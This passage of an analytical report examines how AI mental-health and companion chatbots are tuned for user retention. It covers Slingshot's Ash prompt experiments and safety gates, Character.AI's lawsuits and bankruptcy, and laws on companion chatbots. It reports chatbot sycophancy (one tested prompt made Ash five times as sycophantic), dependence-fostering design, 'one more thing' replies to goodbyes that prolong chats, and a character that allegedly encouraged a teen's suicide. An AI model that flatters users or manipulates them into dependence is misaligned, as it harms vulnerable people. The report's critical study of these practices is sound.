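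"Honest over agreeable" was one of the two strongest winners, which is evidence that tuning for retention doesn't always produce flattery. This fits Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that making an already agreeable chatbot more flattering did not make people more eager to use it again. The other strong winner, "Active identity construction", is harder to judge because the excerpts don't explain it. It could mean giving Ash a more definite personality or helping users describe who they are. A more definite personality might also increase attachment, as the relationship-seeking chatbots did in Kirk's month-long trial.

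Even the sensible instructions could have a drawback. Therapists sometimes raise a subject that a patient is avoiding. Someone who asks for sleep tips every night, and never mentions what keeps them awake, may find the new Ash more pleasant and return more often without getting better. But a chatbot that reads hidden fears into a question about a dog is irritating and probably wrong, so most users may well be better off with the new instructions. Return visits can't show whether that benefit outweighs the drawback.

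### Whether returning is a sign of getting better

Zhu and colleagues defend next-day return as an "adequate proxy" for health because heavier users of Ash tend to improve more. They add that nobody can measure the app's longer-term effect on health unless enough users come back. The second point is reasonable, since Wolfe, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement Phenotypes for a Sample of 102,684 AI Mental Health Chatbot Users*, classed 52% of Ash's users as early dropouts.

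The claim about heavier users is based on the same study. Depression scores fell by 0.54 standard deviations among the most active 1.6% of users ("Power Users" in the study) and by 0.13 among early dropouts. But these figures use scores that a model predicted for 23,813 people. Only 298 people, about 0.3% of the full sample, completed the depression questionnaire both at the start and three weeks later. They showed a similar pattern.

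Slingshot has described a model that predicts these scores from chats, though Wolfe and colleagues may have used a different one. Tieleman, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue*, report that its predictions missed people's questionnaire scores by an average of four points on a scale from 0 to 27. Such a model would be a poor way to check the new prompts, because they steer conversations towards practical matters. A user who felt just as bad but talked mostly about those matters might get a lower predicted score.

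Even with perfect scores, the link wouldn't show that using Ash makes people better. Depression saps energy, so people who are already recovering may find it easier to keep up a daily habit. Something else could also cause both the use and the improvement. *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (2026), a randomised trial with university students, found that those who felt they were working well with the chatbot used it more and improved more.

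Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 motivated people use Ash on 20 days and improve by four points, while 100 hesitant people use it on three days and improve by one. Even if everyone would have improved just as much without Ash, heavier use will correlate with greater improvement. A prompt that gets the hesitant group to use Ash on ten days would then raise retention without helping anyone improve.

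Users may stop because they feel well or because they feel very unwell, as Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026) point out in *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*. Retention understates the app's benefit if recovered users leave, while the remaining users make the app look better than it is if those who are not improving leave. Few people recover from depression overnight, so recovered users leaving would distort next-day return less than monthly retention. But next-day return can still count someone as a failure if Ash solved their small problem in one conversation.

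Van Swearingen and colleagues studied 1,284 people who had used Ash for four weeks. After adjusting for initial life satisfaction, the number of days people used Ash explained only about 1% of the remaining differences in life satisfaction. Each extra day was associated with a rise of 0.027 points on a scale from 0 to 10. If the whole link were causal and the new prompts made everyone use Ash on 13.2% more days, about two extra days a month for these users, life satisfaction would rise by roughly 0.06 points. The number of messages people sent did not predict life satisfaction, so Slingshot was at least right to prefer return visits to conversation length.

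Other studies also give reason for doubt. In a pilot study of Ash (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*), 48% of 305 participants did not respond to the chatbot, even though participants used it on 18 different days on average. *Patterns of Engagement With an AI Conversational Agent for Mental Health* (McAlister, Jewell and Huberty, 2026) surveyed 112 users of another app and found that those who used it briefly but regularly had the worst symptoms, while those with long, clustered sessions had the mildest. The survey was small and measured symptoms only once, but distress may well bring some people back every day, and a company that tracks its return rate would count them as successes.

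*Healthcare Utilization, Chronic Condition Management, and Workplace Functioning* (2026) reports that active users of Ash were in better health than people who registered but didn't become active. People chose whether to use the app, so this difference doesn't show that Ash helped, as the study acknowledges. Slingshot also tells users that Ash "isn't designed to treat, track or diagnose disorders", on a web page reproduced by the FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices. That disclaimer is hard to reconcile with using falling depression scores to justify the retention target.

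### The missing comparison group

Slingshot could have kept a small group of users on the original prompt throughout the eight cycles. Zhu and colleagues explain that company policy forbids leaving people on a prompt the company strongly believes is worse. The motive is decent, but the belief rests mainly on next-day return, and it is uncertain whether that is a good guide to users' health. Slingshot had also considered the original prompt good enough for the public until the first cycle replaced it.

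Without that group, nobody can tell whether the extra people who returned on the second day were still using Ash a month later. The eight gains also may not add up, since some may have faded or overlapped. In Slingshot's own analytics, next-day return across the whole app rose by 13.7% over the period, close to the adjusted estimate. But the app changed in other ways at the same time, and Zhu and colleagues don't treat the rise as confirmation.

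Above all, the missing group means we don't know whether the new prompts made people less depressed, more dependent on Ash, both or neither. Long trials of such apps are possible. In *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026) randomly gave some of 1,964 distressed Mexican women access to a different AI-powered app. After six months, access had improved their mental health by 0.3 standard deviations, with no evidence of harm. Their trial doesn't show that Ash works, or that making an app more habit-forming would make it work better. Slingshot could test that by randomly giving consenting users the old or the new prompt for several months and giving both groups the same depression questionnaire.

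### What the safety gates catch

If return visits are a weak guide to health, users depend on the gates to stop a harmful prompt from winning. The results from cycle 4, given as shares of Ash's messages, show how the gates work.

| Version tested in cycle 4 | Safety violations | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Current prompt | 0.018% | 2.72% |
| Conversational brevity | 0.010% | 13.78% |
| Affirm what is | 0.025% | 2.16% |
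| Depth pacing and jargon ban (promoted) | 0.014% | 2.41% |

A prompt meant to make Ash briefer made it about five times as sycophantic. Clinicians had approved the prompt for testing, presumably because nothing in its wording looked dangerous, but the gate blocked its promotion. OpenAI had no such test for its GPT-4o update in April 2025. Zhu and colleagues don't report how much the rejected prompt improved retention, so it is unclear whether it would have been chosen without the gate.

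They also publish no numerical threshold for either gate. A version fails if it "regresses" against the current prompt. "Affirm what is" had more safety violations than the current prompt, but they don't say whether it failed. If any increase in violations counts as a regression, about half of the versions that are exactly as safe as the current one will fail by chance. If only a statistically clear increase counts, the gate will miss real harm, because violations are so rare. At a rate of 0.018%, 50,000 messages contain nine violations. A version with twice that rate would produce about 18, and a test of that size would miss the difference more often than not.

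Comparing each version only with the one before it could also let small increases build up. If every promoted prompt were 5% more sycophantic than the last, an increase too small to notice in a single test, Ash would be 41% more sycophantic after seven promotions. This doesn't appear to have happened, since sycophancy stayed between about 1.6% and 2.7% throughout, but a fixed limit would still be safer.

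The more basic limit is clear from the promotion rule:

choose the prompt with the highest next-day return, provided that safety violations and sycophancy are no worse than now

This rule includes no measure of dependence on Ash or of time taken away from friends. A change that brings users back by making them more dependent does better under the rule, even if nobody at Slingshot wants that result. Clinicians may object to a prompt for reasons the metrics don't cover, but they judge its wording before anyone has seen its effects, and they approved the brevity prompt.

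Slingshot also has protections outside the gates. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) describes separate software that scans users' messages for signs of suicide risk and displays crisis resources, regardless of Ash's system prompt. Van Swearingen and colleagues also checked for two possible harms over four weeks. Users did not become more grandiose, and they left home slightly more often, though there was no control group. Slingshot could use measures like these as gates, but the tests would have to run for weeks, because dependence and isolation are unlikely to show up within 48 hours.

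## Character.AI and the laws on companion chatbots

Slingshot set its own safety gates and can remove them, but courts and legislatures can impose limits that a company can't drop. Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to characters designed by other users, has faced more legal pressure than most. Parents sued it over their children's deaths, and states also sued it. It stopped offering its main product to minors in late 2025 and filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Character.AI was earning very little from its users' chats, so its case doesn't show that the law defeated the incentive to keep people chatting.

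### Two hours a day

Two former Google researchers founded Character.AI in 2021 and opened the app to the public the next year. By 2023 the company had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1 billion, according to Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026). After the bankruptcy filing, its chief executive, Colin Adams, told the court under oath that about 12 million people used the app each month and that active users averaged 120 minutes a day. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, called that average unusually high for any consumer app. Adams was looking for a buyer, so he had a reason to present the audience as devoted.

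In August 2026 the company took in $5.3 million, of which $2.8 million came from subscriptions and about $2.5 million from advertising. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Computing cost $56.1 million from January to August, or $7 million a month, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which relays figures from Adams's declaration. With 12 million monthly users, the company took in 44 cents per user each month and spent 58 cents on computing.

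If everyone had chatted 10% longer, and advertising income and computing costs had risen in proportion, advertising would have brought in another $250,000 a month and computing would have cost another $700,000. Longer conversations would have been profitable only if they led enough people to subscribe. The real gap may have been smaller, because a company pays for some computers whether or not anyone is chatting.

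### The lawsuits and the ban on open-ended chat

Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued Character.AI in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. He had become obsessed with a character that allegedly encouraged him to end his life, TIME reported. Other families also sued, including two in Colorado and one in New York who filed on the same day in September 2025, according to Law360's *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and rehired its founders, agreed to settle several of these cases, including Garcia's. As a result, no jury decided whether the chatbot's design had contributed to a death, although a jury did rule on the harm Meta's and YouTube's platforms caused a young user.

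After Garcia sued, the company added a pop-up that directed people to a crisis line when they mentioned self-harm, and a notice that appeared after an hour of continuous use. In December 2024 it announced a separate model for teenagers, and in March 2025 it began offering parents a weekly email about how much time their children spent and which characters they talked to. After these changes, a teenager could still dismiss the one-hour notice and keep talking to the same character.

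On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November, as Nolan reported in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (2025). Minors could still create characters and reread old chats, so JD Supra's *Social Links* called it a "partial ban". The Kentucky Attorney General (2026), who sued the company in January, alleges that the ban applied only to people who reported being under 18.

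Lawsuits and regulators probably drove the decision to remove minors, but the company also had a financial reason to settle its legal troubles. It had hired an investment bank in August 2025 to look for a buyer or new funding. *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the bank approached about 28 parties and heard repeatedly that "the litigation and regulatory overhang on Character was too great". Removing minors would have made the company easier to sell, though this is an inference from the dates. If it is right, liability affected the product through investors as well as through the courts.

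The ban's effect on use is hard to estimate. A news summary, *Character.AI bans chatbots for teens after lawsuits blame app for deaths*, put teenagers at 10% of 20 million monthly users. Losing all of them would have left 18 million, but Adams reported 12 million a year later. Some of the missing 6 million may have been minors registered as adults. Others may have been adults who disliked the advertisements or the cheaper models the company had switched to. The two totals may also have been counted differently. Rijo points out that Adams did not tell the court whether his figures for users and time spent dated from before or after the change.

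Revenue rose despite the ban, with monthly advertising income growing from about $0.5 million in July 2025 to about $2.5 million in August 2026. But the company had only just started selling advertisements, and it signed a new revenue-sharing deal in March 2026, so this growth could have hidden a loss from the ban.

### Why the company failed

In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". In a court application, its lawyers cited high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Adams wrote that the company had struggled with profitability "at all times". Koebler reports that, according to the filings, legal costs contributed to the bankruptcy, but the business was unsustainable even without them.

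The cost of running the models accounts for most of the losses, and the lawsuits help explain why nobody would cover them. OpenAI has lost money too, but investors kept funding it. Character.AI had already cut staff and reduced its computing costs from $13.8 million a month in 2024, partly by replacing its own models with adapted open ones. Without the lawsuits, it might have raised enough money to keep going until it broke even, or it might have failed a year later.

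Koebler calls the bankruptcy one of the first dominoes to fall in an AI bubble, which goes beyond what the filings show. A companion app that earns 44 cents a month per user is a poor guide to the prospects of companies that sell coding tools to businesses.

Character.AI announced the result of its bankruptcy auction on 2 December 2026 in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won the app, brand and models with a bid of over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney separately agreed to pay $20 million for certain legal claims and a licence to some of the technology. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) reported that a venture fund set up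 the winning bidder in November and that a court hearing on 7 and 8 December will decide whether the deals go ahead.

The price is about 3% of the 2023 valuation, but someone was still willing to pay for the audience. The buyer in this kind of sale can often avoid taking on the seller's old debts and legal claims. The threat of lawsuits can therefore drive a company out of business without changing the product. State attorneys general anticipated this problem. Two days after the bankruptcy filing, they told the court that any sale would have to address child safety, age checks and privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

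### What the laws require

Laws can bind whoever owns the app. New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025 and California's SB 243 on 1 January 2026. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published draft rules on human-like AI services on 27 December 2025. The table describes the draft, and the final rules may differ.

| | California | New York | China (draft) |
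|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure that the chatbot is AI | If a reasonable person could be misled; always for known minors | At the start, at most once a day, then every three hours of continued use | Prominently, and again if a user seems too dependent |
| Break reminder | Every three hours, for known minors | None | After two hours of continuous use |
| Suicide and self-harm | A published protocol to prevent harmful content and refer people to crisis services | A protocol to detect suicidal thoughts and refer people to crisis services | A person takes over if a user states an intention, and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
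| Fostering dependence | No specific rule | No specific rule | Companies may not make it a design goal |
| Leaving a chat | No specific rule | No specific rule | Companies must offer an easy exit and stop when asked |
| Penalty | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day | Regulators can order changes or suspend a service |

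California also requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop their companion chatbots from showing sexually explicit images to users known to be minors or telling them to engage in sexual conduct. Companies must warn that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.

The American reminders would rarely interrupt anyone. An average Character.AI user who spent the full 120 minutes in one sitting would finish an hour before the three-hour reminder was due. New York's reminder tells people that they aren't talking to a human, which most of them know, and doesn't suggest that they stop. The Chinese threshold is closer to actual use, but the average user would only just reach it.

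An earlier version of California's SB 243 would have regulated engagement more directly, by requiring companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more. The legislature removed this requirement before passing the bill. A company can therefore comply with SB 243 while training its chatbot on whether users send another message. It can also let a character answer a goodbye with "one more thing", the tactic that kept people chatting longest in experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, though a more general consumer-protection law might forbid this.

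China's draft covers both practices more directly. Its rule on leaving is clear, because a chatbot either stops when asked or does not. The ban on designing for dependence is much harder to apply, since few companies would write down such a goal. A regulator would have to decide when a target such as Slingshot's, for users to return the next day, becomes an attempt to create dependence, and the draft gives little guidance on this.

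### What a regulator can check

Anyone with a test account can check the disclosures, reminders and exits. Common Sense Media found gaps in ChatGPT's break reminders by chatting with it for three hours. Testers can also send messages about suicide and record how often the chatbot refers them to a crisis line, but they need many attempts and long conversations to find rare or gradual failures.

Outsiders can't see whether a company knows that a user is a minor. California requires its reminders only when the company does know, which gives companies a reason not to ask users their age. Colorado has tried to close a similar gap in its privacy law, whose duties also apply to companies that wilfully disregard signs that a user is under 18.

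From July 2027, companies must tell California each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. The count will be difficult to interpret unless regulators also know how many users mentioned suicide. In a hypothetical example, one app makes 1,000 referrals after 1,100 users mention suicide, and another makes 2,000 after 10,000 users do. The second app reports twice as many referrals but fails to refer 80% of those users, compared with 9% at the first.

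A regulator would need a company's reward signals, A/B test results and reasons for choosing one version over another to judge whether it had designed for dependence. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can demand such records. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they protect children and how they make money from engagement. The FTC issued these orders for a study, without accusing any company of breaking the law. It began a comparable study of social media and video streaming in December 2020 and published a report in September 2024. Rijo's account of Character.AI's legal troubles in October 2026 includes the order but no findings.

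The penalties matter most to small companies. New York's maximum of $15,000 a day comes to about $5.5 million a year. That was slightly more than a month's revenue for Character.AI, but only about 0.5% of the $1 billion a year that ChatGPT's advertisements were earning by August 2026. Private lawsuits in California could cost more if many users sued, but each user would have to show that the violation had injured them.

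These laws do not seem to have caused any of the major product changes so far. Character.AI's ban went well beyond anything California or New York requires. OpenAI introduced break reminders in August 2025, after New York's governor had signed that state's law but before either law took effect. Meta suspended teenagers' access to its characters days before a trial. The timing of the Character.AI and Meta decisions fits lawsuits and investigations better than it fits the laws. But the laws are still new, and their main effect may be to stop companies from reversing such changes later.

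### Objections to regulating engagement

Character.AI argued in Garcia's case that its users have a constitutional right to receive what a chatbot writes. In May 2025 the judge declined, at that early stage, to treat the output as protected speech, and the company asked for an immediate appeal, according to MLex's *Character Technologies seeks appeal on question of users' rights* (2025). The case settled before a higher court ruled on the question.

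The free-speech objection is strong against a broad ban on fostering dependence, because a regulator who decides how affectionate a character may be is judging the content of its writing. The regulator would also have trouble telling a manipulative love story from a good one. The objection is much weaker against a required notice that the user is talking to a machine, because American courts have long allowed governments to require factual statements about products. It is also weaker against a rule that a chatbot must stop when the user asks, because that rule restricts very little speech that the user wants to hear.

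Some people would rather let companies set their own limits. In Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*, Kathleen Farley of Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, compared Character.AI's age limit to the ratings that film and video-game companies apply voluntarily. But Character.AI acted only after several families had sued it, so its decision was only partly voluntary.

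To keep minors out, a company may ask adults for identity documents or study their behaviour, and JD Supra notes that these age checks create privacy and discrimination risks. The FTC has nevertheless backed age verification. A speaker at its January 2026 workshop described an FTC order as recognising the technology's growing importance in protecting children (FTC (2026)). Lawmakers can avoid some of these risks by writing rules that protect users of all ages, such as New York's disclosures and China's proposed right to leave, which require no proof of age. These rules also cover adults, who can become dependent on a chatbot too.

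The most sympathetic objection is that restrictions take support away from lonely people. Even the Tech Justice Law Project (2025), which represented Garcia against Character.AI, raised a version of it. The group worried about suddenly cutting off young people who had become emotionally dependent. Teenagers had less than four weeks between the announcement and the deadline. The group also complained that the features encouraging dependence remained in place for adults.

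This is a good argument for phasing out access gradually and helping people find other support, but not much of one against break reminders or easy exits, which leave the companion available the next day. The benefit of warm companions is also uncertain, since a month of conversation with one did not improve people's emotional or social health in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. Users can also lose a companion without any new law. When Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, it warned that it would close the platform if no suitable buyer appeared, which would have cut off its adult users too. None of the duties in the table would have required it to give those users notice.
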